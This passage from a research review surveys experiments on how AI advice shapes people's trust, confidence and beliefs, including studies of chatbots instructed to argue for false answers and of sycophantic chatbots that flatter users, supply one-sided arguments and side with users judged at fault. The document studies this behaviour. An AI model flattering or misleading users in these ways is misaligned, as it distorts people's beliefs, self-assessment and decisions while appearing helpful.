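| 2 | one they were unsure about | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | one they were confidently right about | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | one they were confidently right about | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | one they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | yes | 90% | 55% | – |

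When people got feedback, they trusted an AI with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence because it randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, and the AI had to talk people out of correct answers that they held with 95% confidence on average.

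Participants' trust in the AI started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its view, before it had any track record. When the AI had a helpful record, this figure was 90% by the fifth conversation, but the increase was not reliable. Feedback mainly lowered trust in advisors that made mistakes.

Even with feedback, people learned less than they should have. After the advisor gets four out of four questions wrong, someone who began with no idea of its reliability should put its chance of being right next time at about one in six, which makes its advice a reason to choose the other option. In the first experiment, 61% still followed it on a question they were unsure about, whereas Jones and colleagues would expect roughly 40% to switch by chance. In the participants' defence, they heard arguments and not just a verdict, and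 a good argument deserves some weight whoever makes it.

The participants who got no feedback are harder to fault, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Each participant had been confidently right about two of the four early questions and confidently wrong about the other two. The helpful AI agreed with participants when they were right and disagreed when they were wrong, and the unhelpful AI did the opposite. Both therefore disagreed with participants on half of the questions they felt sure about. Participants couldn't tell the two AIs apart by checking the advice against their own opinions, which is how a user might catch an unreliable assistant in ordinary life. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this could have blocked learning.

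She could still judge their arguments, and people did so to some extent. In the early conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The roughly half who still disagreed after hearing a false argument ought to have trusted the AI less the next time, as Nadia should when the assistant contradicts something she is sure of, but there was no sign of this in the fifth conversation.

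The second experiment shows the same gap between the two kinds of belief. Participants who got no feedback rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. They gave the helpful AI an average of 3.0 and the unhelpful AI 4.0, so they had noticed some difference, yet they followed both equally often. Judged by a trust questionnaire alone, these users would have seemed partly protected from the unhelpful AI, but their answers in the task show that they weren't.

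How well people resisted a false argument depended on what they already knew. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage when people were 50% confident in their first answer, and an advantage of about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People consult assistants mostly about things they don't know, where they are least able to resist a false argument.

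These figures don't show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The AI was instructed to persuade, the questions were chosen to be difficult and often counterintuitive, and no assistant in general use is wrong every time. It is also unclear whether the 48% were irrational. They couldn't look up the answers, and most people have found such assistants to be usually right. Their beliefs became less accurate, but it can be reasonable to defer to a source that has earned some trust elsewhere.

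Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line stating the AI's answer, without any discussion, which helps separate the effect of the source's record from the effect of conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source with a helpful record, and 6% followed a hint from a source with an unhelpful one. Conversation made the AI more persuasive overall, but on the main measure it didn't make people reliably better or worse at using the record.

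In the fourth experiment, human advisors were given the same assignments as the AI. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. A helpful record made the AI more persuasive but made little difference for the humans, who persuaded participants in the fifth disagreement 51% of the time with a helpful record and 45% with a mixed one. The humans often argued badly even for correct answers, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. This experiment therefore compares what humans and AIs wrote as well as what people think of them, unlike the experiment with relabelled advice.

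### Small biases over many exchanges

A small influence in each exchange can add up if the AI always errs in the same direction. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The sets were balanced, but people called about 53% of them sad. An AI trained on these answers classified about 65% of the sets as sad. New participants then gave their own answer to each set, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. The share of sets they called sad rose from about 50% to about 56% during the experiment. Exchanges with other people did not produce a comparable drift.

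The participants had come to share some of the AI's bias, and they often underestimated how much it had influenced them. This danger differs from being talked out of one correct answer, because every exchange can look reasonable. It also depends on the AI being wrong in a consistent way. In another experiment by the same researchers, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate themselves.

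## Experiments on confidence and calibration when people use AI

Someone can follow an AI's advice to a better answer and still end up too sure of it. People are usually overconfident even without AI, so the question is whether AI widens the gap between how sure they are and how often they are right. Most studies that compare people working with and without AI find no clear sign that it does, though one finds that it can.

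"Confidence" means different things in these studies. A participant could say how likely her answer to a question is to be right, how many of 20 questions she thinks she answered correctly, or how likely the AI's answer is to be right. She can be confident by one of these measures and not by another.

### More accurate and more overconfident

Suppose Nadia answers 100 questions alone, says she is 70% sure of each answer, and gets 60 right. With an assistant, she answers 100 similar questions, says 90% each time, and gets 75 right. Her accuracy has risen by 15 points, but her confidence has risen by 20, even on the questions she gets wrong, so her overconfidence has grown from 10 points to 15.

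When someone gives the same confidence for every answer, her Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

Alone: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.10² = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25

With the assistant: 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.15² ≈ 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.21

The first part falls because she is right more often. The second part, the penalty for overconfidence, more than doubles (from 0.01 to 0.0225), but it is small and the total still improves.

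Whether Nadia is better off with the assistant depends on what she does with her answers. If she only has to choose them, the assistant helps, because she makes 25 mistakes instead of 40. But suppose she bets on each answer by paying what she thinks is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if she is right. Alone, she pays $70 for tickets worth $60 on average, so she loses an average of $10 per ticket. With the assistant, she pays $90 for tickets worth $75 on average, so her average loss rises to $15.

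### Estimated and actual scores on a law school test

The best-known evidence of overconfidence with AI comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2026 as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to consult at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right.

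That study had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people who had taken the same test without help in an earlier study by other researchers. They averaged 9.5 correct answers, and in a statistical model their tendency to overestimate themselves was about half that of the ChatGPT users. But the two samples came from different studies, and the question about their own scores was worded differently, since only the ChatGPT users were asked how many they had solved "using the AI".

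The second study recruited its own comparison group and offered everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately. The table shows the results for 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it. Its last two rows combine the average confidence that Fernandes and colleagues report for right and wrong answers.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 (67%) | 9.7 (49%) |
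| Estimated correct answers | 17.1 (86%) | 13.6 (68%) |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100 | about 85 | about 75 |
| Confidence minus percentage correct | about 18 | about 27 |

ChatGPT made people both more accurate and more confident. They overestimated their scores by the same amount with and without it. Their confidence in individual answers exceeded their accuracy by less when they used it, though they rated confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", whose points aren't strictly probabilities.

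The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited to use it, mostly for finishing too quickly. This weakens the comparison, because removing more fast finishers from one group could have raised or lowered its average overconfidence.

Even so, the second study is better evidence than the first about what AI does, and it doesn't support the usual summary that AI makes people overestimate their performance. That summary is the headline of a news article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, illustrates the findings with a gap that widens when people use AI. Koch's broader point, that people's output can improve without their judgment of it improving, fits both studies.

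The ChatGPT users may have overestimated their scores mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT. In the first study, they thought it would get between 17 and 18 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Someone who believed this and copied its answers would overestimate her own score by about four, even if she remembered exactly which answers she had copied. More than half of the participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers. People working alone also overestimated their scores by about four points, but trust in ChatGPT can't explain their error, so the causes may differ between the two groups.

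Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer by the same person were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without, compared with 50% by chance. So the AI neither helped nor hurt people's rather weak sense of which answers to doubt.

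In both studies, ChatGPT users who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

### Long answers and confident wording

People's confidence in an AI's answer depends partly on how the answer is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each was to be right. According to Koch, 301 people took part. They generally overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

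Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the AI's answers and mainly compared it with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer. The experiment can't show whether people would have been better calibrated without AI. But it does show that people's confidence was misplaced partly because the wording of the AI's explanations didn't reflect the model's internal confidence. Rewording the explanations to reflect it partly fixed the problem. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

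Participants in the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues made the opposite error. They underrated the AI, which gave a verdict without explaining it. A fluent explanation gives people more to be impressed by, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this explains the contrast.

Neutral wording can persuade people more than emphatic wording. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and contested opinions before and after reading an AI's reply. The replies varied in detail and in tone, which was hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral (the model's default) or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged replies, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Replies with more facts, sources and statistics also moved beliefs further.

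On the factual claims, the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. However, the AI was always right about these claims, so anyone who became surer of what it said also became more accurate. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people become surer of an AI's mistakes, which is the harm we would worry about most. It also had no group that reconsidered the claims without AI.

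In this experiment, the assistant's tone was unrelated to its accuracy, but the participants had no way to know that. Giving less weight to hedged replies is reasonable if assistants usually hedge when they are likely to be wrong, but it makes people's confidence worse calibrated if tone and accuracy are unrelated.

### When people take on the AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of answers they reach themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence for each person before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged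 80.4%, so it was well calibrated.

Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in the middle stage and was still about 0.3 standard deviations below its starting level in the last stage, when participants no longer had the AI. The researchers told half the participants after each question whether they had been right. This feedback weakened the effect, and among those who received it, the change no longer differed reliably from zero in the last stage.

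The participants were right only about 64% of the time without AI, and this didn't improve over the three stages. A confidence of 80% was about right for the AI but too high for them. The measure counts a change from 70% to 78% and a change from 95% to 85% both as moving towards the AI, but the first would make someone more overconfident and the second would make them better calibrated. Aligning with the AI's confidence can therefore worsen calibration, but may sometimes improve it.

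Everybody worked with the same AI, and nobody made all 120 predictions alone, so it is hard to tell whether participants followed the AI or tended to settle near 80% with practice. Koch says participants kept the higher confidence they had acquired from a highly confident AI, but showing that would require a second group with a less confident AI. A chatbot can also raise people's confidence without stating any of its own, as the confirming chatbot did in the 2-4-6 experiment. Experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots test this further.

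In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) looked for similar effects in an open-ended task. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and rated their confidence in their own planning from 1 to 7 before and after each one. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see advice written by GPT-4. Among those who asked for it, the more confident planners wrote slightly less complete plans, while among those who declined it, confidence was weakly linked to more complete plans. AI may have disrupted people's calibration, but the two groups also differed from the start, since those who asked for advice had been less confident in themselves.

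The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or not on two of their four events. Plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice didn't reliably change that relationship, so the earlier sign of disrupted calibration did not reappear.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice increased people's confidence in themselves. The evidence is thin, since self-confidence after the task did not differ between the groups overall. The conclusion rests on a slightly weaker link between confidence before and after the task in the group that got advice, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.042). The advice also did not change how confident people felt about the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. The lasting effect that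 Li and colleagues found may occur only when the AI states its confidence, or after many more than two exchanges.

The finding that calibration was unchanged is also limited because a seven-point rating can't show whether someone is overconfident. No standard defines how complete a plan should be when its writer rates herself 5, so the ratings can only show whether the more confident people did better. Participants also gave the ratings used for this finding before the task, when they hadn't yet read the advice. Their ratings after the task had no reliable relationship with how complete the plans were.

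The researchers had deliberately left important steps out of the AI's advice. People who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. The plans made with advice were fuller, so a measure of overall quality would not show that they lacked more of these steps.

### Other comparisons with people working without AI

In one trial, people who used AI were better calibrated than people who didn't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions to 57 people with little or no background in the subject, who worked with either several language models or the internet alone. Both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without. At every confidence level above 40%, AI users scored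 higher than equally confident people without AI.

AI users were also more accurate and more confident overall, which complicates the result. Suppose that, without AI, people are 100% sure of 10 answers out of 100 and get 35% of those right, and are 30% sure of the other 90 and get 20% right. With AI, they are 100% sure of 50 answers and get 45% right, and are 30% sure of the other 50 and get 25% right. The AI users are more accurate at both levels of confidence, but their average confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 points, compared with 15.5 points without AI, because they are certain much more often. Zhang and colleagues show that AI users were more often right than people without AI at the same level of confidence. We can't tell from this comparison whether the average gap between confidence and accuracy was also smaller. The sample is also small. Only ten people answered the written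 and multiple-choice questions, and they switched between using AI and using only the internet from one task to the next.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports no clear effect of AI use on how accurately people judged their own performance. Its 704 participants, divided among a no-AI group and four groups that used AI in different ways, predicted their scores on a six-question final test. All five groups underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with a plain assistant, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. If the difference between the no-AI and plain-assistant groups is real, people who used the assistant were more confident relative to their results, and this made their estimates more accurate because people underestimated themselves without AI.

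The chance that a participant was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was 75% in the no-AI group and 70% with the plain assistant, again not a reliable difference. The measure left out anyone without at least one right and one wrong answer, which was nearly half the people in these two groups, so the study can't rule out a modest effect.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*. Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help from AI, and confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. People became overconfident when the AI took over the judgement, but underconfident when it took over both remembering the information and judging it. AI can therefore worsen calibration by making people underconfident, and a study that tests only for overconfidence could miss this or even record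 it as an improvement.

These results probably differ partly because the tasks differ. On the law school questions, people without AI were already so overconfident that ChatGPT could raise their confidence by ten points without widening the gap between confidence and accuracy. On a task where people already judge their own accuracy well, the same rise would make them overconfident unless their accuracy rose too.

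### Reading arguments for both answers

Showing users the case for each side might protect them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5, and gave a probability again. Half of them first read an argument by a language model for each of the two answers. The researchers told everyone that the model was right most of the time. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly.

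Accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the 75% that people would have reached by always following the model. The group that read the arguments had a worse Brier score than the other group (0.376 vs. 0.329). Because both groups talked to the model, this difference compares two ways of using AI and doesn't show how AI use itself affects calibration.

The two scores look too high for the usual 0-to-1 scale. The group without arguments was right 69% of the time, so it would have scored only 0.31 even if it had claimed certainty about every answer. The scores are probably on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, which would make them about 0.19 and 0.16 on the scale used for Nadia.

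A worse Brier score can come from too little confidence as well as too much. The people who read the arguments may have scored worse because they were too hesitant about answers that were right. They were right slightly more often (73%, though the difference could be chance), and they moved less towards the model's answer. On average, they multiplied their odds on it by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. Starting from 50%, that would take them to 74% and the others to 83%. Recchia and colleagues' other planned calibration measures showed no difference between the groups.

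When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't. But they also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the choice between the two methods depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

Looking things up does not reliably solve the problem either. In a second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then did their own research online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

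### What a single confidence rating leaves out

Suppose one user's belief in a claim goes from 70% to 75, 80, 85 and then 90% as an assistant repeats itself. Another user's belief goes from 70% to 95, 40 and then 90% as the assistant keeps changing its answer. If 75% of the claims that each user ends up 90% sure of are true, the two are equally overconfident, and a study that records only final probabilities can't distinguish them. Uncertainty reduction is 0.12 for both, but movement is 0.01 for the first user and about 0.62 for the second. The first user needs to stop treating repetition as new evidence, while the second needs to keep giving weight to earlier replies when a new one arrives.

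Wu and colleagues questioned people before and after, which shows how much their beliefs changed overall but not how they changed in between. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best guesses and confidence at regular intervals, and AI users were more confident at every point. But, as in the 2-4-6 experiment, a participant who changed her guess was then rating her confidence in a different answer, so her ratings may not show how her confidence in any one answer changed over time.

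Calibration also can't be measured for matters of opinion. In the opinion half of the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the share of responses that agreed with the AI rose from 50% to 65%, but researchers can't use calibration to tell whether the people who changed their minds were too easily persuaded or had heard a good argument.

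## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

To test how a chatbot's agreement affects people's beliefs, researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot that sides with them, for example by assuring them that they did nothing wrong in a family quarrel. The rest go to a comparison group, and the results depend heavily on what that group gets. If it gets a chatbot that criticises the user, a difference between the groups could mean that agreement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both.

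### Political attitudes after a flattering chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that agreement hardens political opinions, from three experiments with 3,285 people in all. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate the views of one group and question those of another. A third group discussed gun control with the standard chatbot, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. This last group comes close to a no-AI control, since its members also answered twice but learned nothing about guns in between.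 The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the chatbot instructed to flatter users made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme (further from neutral) and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes were small. Rathje and colleagues had expected the standard chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. The first experiment had only about 270 people per group, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

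The third experiment tested which part of the flattery made attitudes more extreme. It compared versions of the flattering and disagreeable chatbots that gave facts with versions that only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people had more extreme attitudes after talking to the flattering one than after talking to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation made the chat more enjoyable, but the difference in attitudes came from one-sided facts. The simulated users in Batista and Griffiths and in Chandra and colleagues mistakenly treat evidence picked to suit them as a fair sample. Real participants seem to have made the same mistake, since they rated the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

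The flattering chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Moore and Healy distinguish this kind of overconfidence, about how one compares with others, from being too sure of a claim. The certainty ratings are closer to measuring the second kind, but nobody can check their calibration because they concern matters of opinion.

### Who was in the right

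Much larger effects appear in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

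Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

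| | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average for the flattering AI minus the average for the disapproving one. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received responses from the disapproving AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received responses from the flattering one.

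The effects may have been smaller in the live chats because participants had been there for the conflict and knew far more about it than someone imagining it from a description. The chatbot's reply was a smaller part of their evidence, so they had less reason to defer to it.

In the second experiment, half the participants thought another person had written the reply. They trusted it more than those who thought an AI had written it, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally. Trust ratings were a poor guide to influence here, as they were when Jones and colleagues compared helpful and unhelpful advisors.

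The flattering chatbot in the live chats was realistic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, but the study compared it with a chatbot that disapproved of what the user had done. Users' ratings of how much they felt in the right averaged roughly 5.2 with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. This difference could come from the flattery, the criticism or both. If people who talked to no AI would also have averaged 5.2, for example, the criticism produced all of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

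It is also hard to say which group judged better. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had agreed that the person was wrong, so the flattering reply led people away from the consensus. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes ones. Some of those participants were presumably in the right, and the disapproving chatbot misled them.

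### Flattery against a neutral chatbot

Most of the effects on belief shrink or disappear when researchers compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

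People with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. They were not significantly more inclined than the neutral group to rate themselves above the average person (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26), but they showed a weak tendency to rate themselves above the people they knew (0.11, p = 0.08). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one flattering conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had a neutral conversation.

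The disapproving chatbot may have produced most of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. Alternatively, the neutral chatbot may also have made people more certain, because they took its failure to object as agreement. A comparison with people who used no AI would decide between these explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues included a no-AI group in the three-week study, but their main comparisons are between chatbots.

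The three weeks of conversations were also a weak test of the spiral that Chandra and colleagues modelled, in which a user keeps returning to one claim and the chatbot keeps supporting it. Participants could choose from 16 topics, and the chatbot did not remember earlier conversations.

Flattery might also affect beliefs indirectly, by discouraging people from getting a second opinion. In another of these experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Immediately after the chat, the flattered group felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it (by 0.18 standard deviations). Over the three-week study, however, flattery had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others.

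### Thirty decisions with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the best test of ordinary assistants, because it has a control without AI, a chatbot that resembles the ones people use, and a wide range of questions. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 decisions that economists commonly study, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, how much money to give a stranger, how much tax someone owes, and how far to revise a probability after new evidence.

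Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a stranger a lot or a little. In about a third of cases, they then decided straight away. In another third, they first chatted for 2.5 to 4 minutes with a chatbot instructed to be friendly and brief. In the rest, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each chat opened with a message stating the participant's leaning, so the chatbot had something to agree with.

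In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot agreed with participants more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticised them, on all 30 decisions. They also listed 201 arguments that could come up and had a language model record which ones the chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning.

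People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, whereas taking this support at face value should have pushed them further apart. The table gives the gap between the two groups' average final choices, in standard deviations.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
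| Change in the gap compared with no AI | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups, which moved towards each other by similar amounts. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of this convergence, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI.

The gap narrowed on 25 of the 30 decisions, and on ten of these the narrowing was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). The gap widened at that significance level on only one decision, how much to pay for coffee. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction.

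The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high because three of the decisions offered only two options. When nearly everyone picks the option they already leaned towards, almost any change of mind narrows the gap between the two sides. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran the analysis using how certain people were about which option was better, instead of their choices, for those three decisions. This reduced the convergence to 0.13 standard deviations.

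Most of the researchers surveyed did not expect this result. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. The survey had first asked them how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have primed them to think of the danger.

Seven of the 30 decisions had an objectively correct answer. On those, the errors of people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people with no AI. They were also more confident in their answers, and on the other decisions they were more confident that they had chosen what was best for them. These results don't show whether people became better or worse calibrated.

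### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model to explain why a slanted adviser would bring people's views closer together. In the model, users know roughly how much an AI flatters and correct for it. Suppose one person leans towards putting $700 of her $1,000 in shares and another leans towards $300. The AI's unslanted estimate of the best amount is $500, but it shifts its advice $100 towards each user's preference, so it recommends $600 to the first person and $400 to the second. If both know about the shift, they undo it and arrive at $500. If each then moves halfway from their own figure to $500, they end up at $600 and $400, and the gap between them falls from $400 to $200.

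Users who don't know about the shift still converge, but less. They take $600 and $400 at face value and move halfway, to $650 and $350, which leaves a gap of $300.

Now suppose the AI shifts its advice by $300 while users still expect $100. It recommends $800 to the user who started at $700 and $200 to the user who started at $300. Both correct for the $100 they expect and return to their starting points, so the gap between them stays at $400. This is close to what happened with the extra-sycophantic chatbot. In the model, flattery distorts decisions only when it exceeds what people are used to.

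Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others (p = 0.02), which fits this model if frequent users know better how much chatbots flatter. But they also rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have converged more just because they gave the advice more weight.

The correction is also often harder than in the model, where anyone who knows the size of the constant shift can subtract it. A user whose assistant leaves out the arguments against her view can guess that some exist, but she can't work out what they are.

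The contents of the chats do support the broader idea that people converged because they learned something. People converged more in chats where the AI stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. On the questions with correct answers, they converged more when the AI mentioned a number near the right one. These are correlations, and participants who already had doubts may have asked questions that drew out the opposing arguments.

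Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether people simply benefited from more time to think, because the no-AI group went straight from stating a leaning to deciding. They found no link between convergence and chat length. This is weak evidence against the idea, because nearly all the chats lasted between 2.5 and 4 minutes.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than the titles and headlines suggest. Neither Rathje and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that a standard chatbot reliably pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. Both found that a chatbot instructed to flatter did more to keep or harden people's views than one that disagreed or flattered less. Their results differ on how people who talked to the flattering chatbot compare with people who didn't discuss the question with an AI. In Rathje and colleagues' study of political issues,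 people who talked to the flattering chatbot became slightly more extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study of economic decisions, people's views ended up about as far apart in one group as in the other.

The topics may explain this. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot can tell them little that would change their minds, and its slant may account for more of any effect it has. A participant who has just learned an economic game may not have noticed something basic about it. In one of the games, each dollar that a player puts into a shared fund returns only 40 cents to her, and an assistant that points this out can change her decision however friendly it is. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference in convergence between complex and simple decisions, or between decisions with and without correct answers, which counts against this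 explanation. Still, they suggest that flattery might do more harm on questions tied to people's identities.

The two studies also measured different things. Rathje and colleagues asked for opinions, and participants could claim stronger ones without risking any money. Most of the economic decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study involved real money. People can also become more confident without choosing differently, and their participants became more confident while their choices moved towards the middle.

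Measures of extremity and convergence can even give very different results for the same change in belief. If someone goes from strongly supporting gun control to opposing it just as strongly, their extremity stays the same, but the measured gap between supporters and opponents changes a lot.

### Whether people prefer agreement

People prefer chatbots that agree with them to ones that disagree. Rathje and colleagues found that participants enjoyed flattering chatbots more than disagreeable ones and chose to use them more. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and those in the live chats rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot for similar questions.

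People also tended to prefer a flattering chatbot even when they could choose a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. Many people therefore seem to know that they are giving up some objectivity for a chatbot that makes them feel understood.

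Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that people want more flattery than they already get.

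Cheng and colleagues fear that users' preferences will keep companies from reducing sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the same preferences won't increase it, which could also be true. They sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had shown no upward trend since 2024. This test covers only the first reply to a question about an economic decision, so it can't show how the models behave late in a long conversation about someone's marriage.

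### What convergence can and can't show

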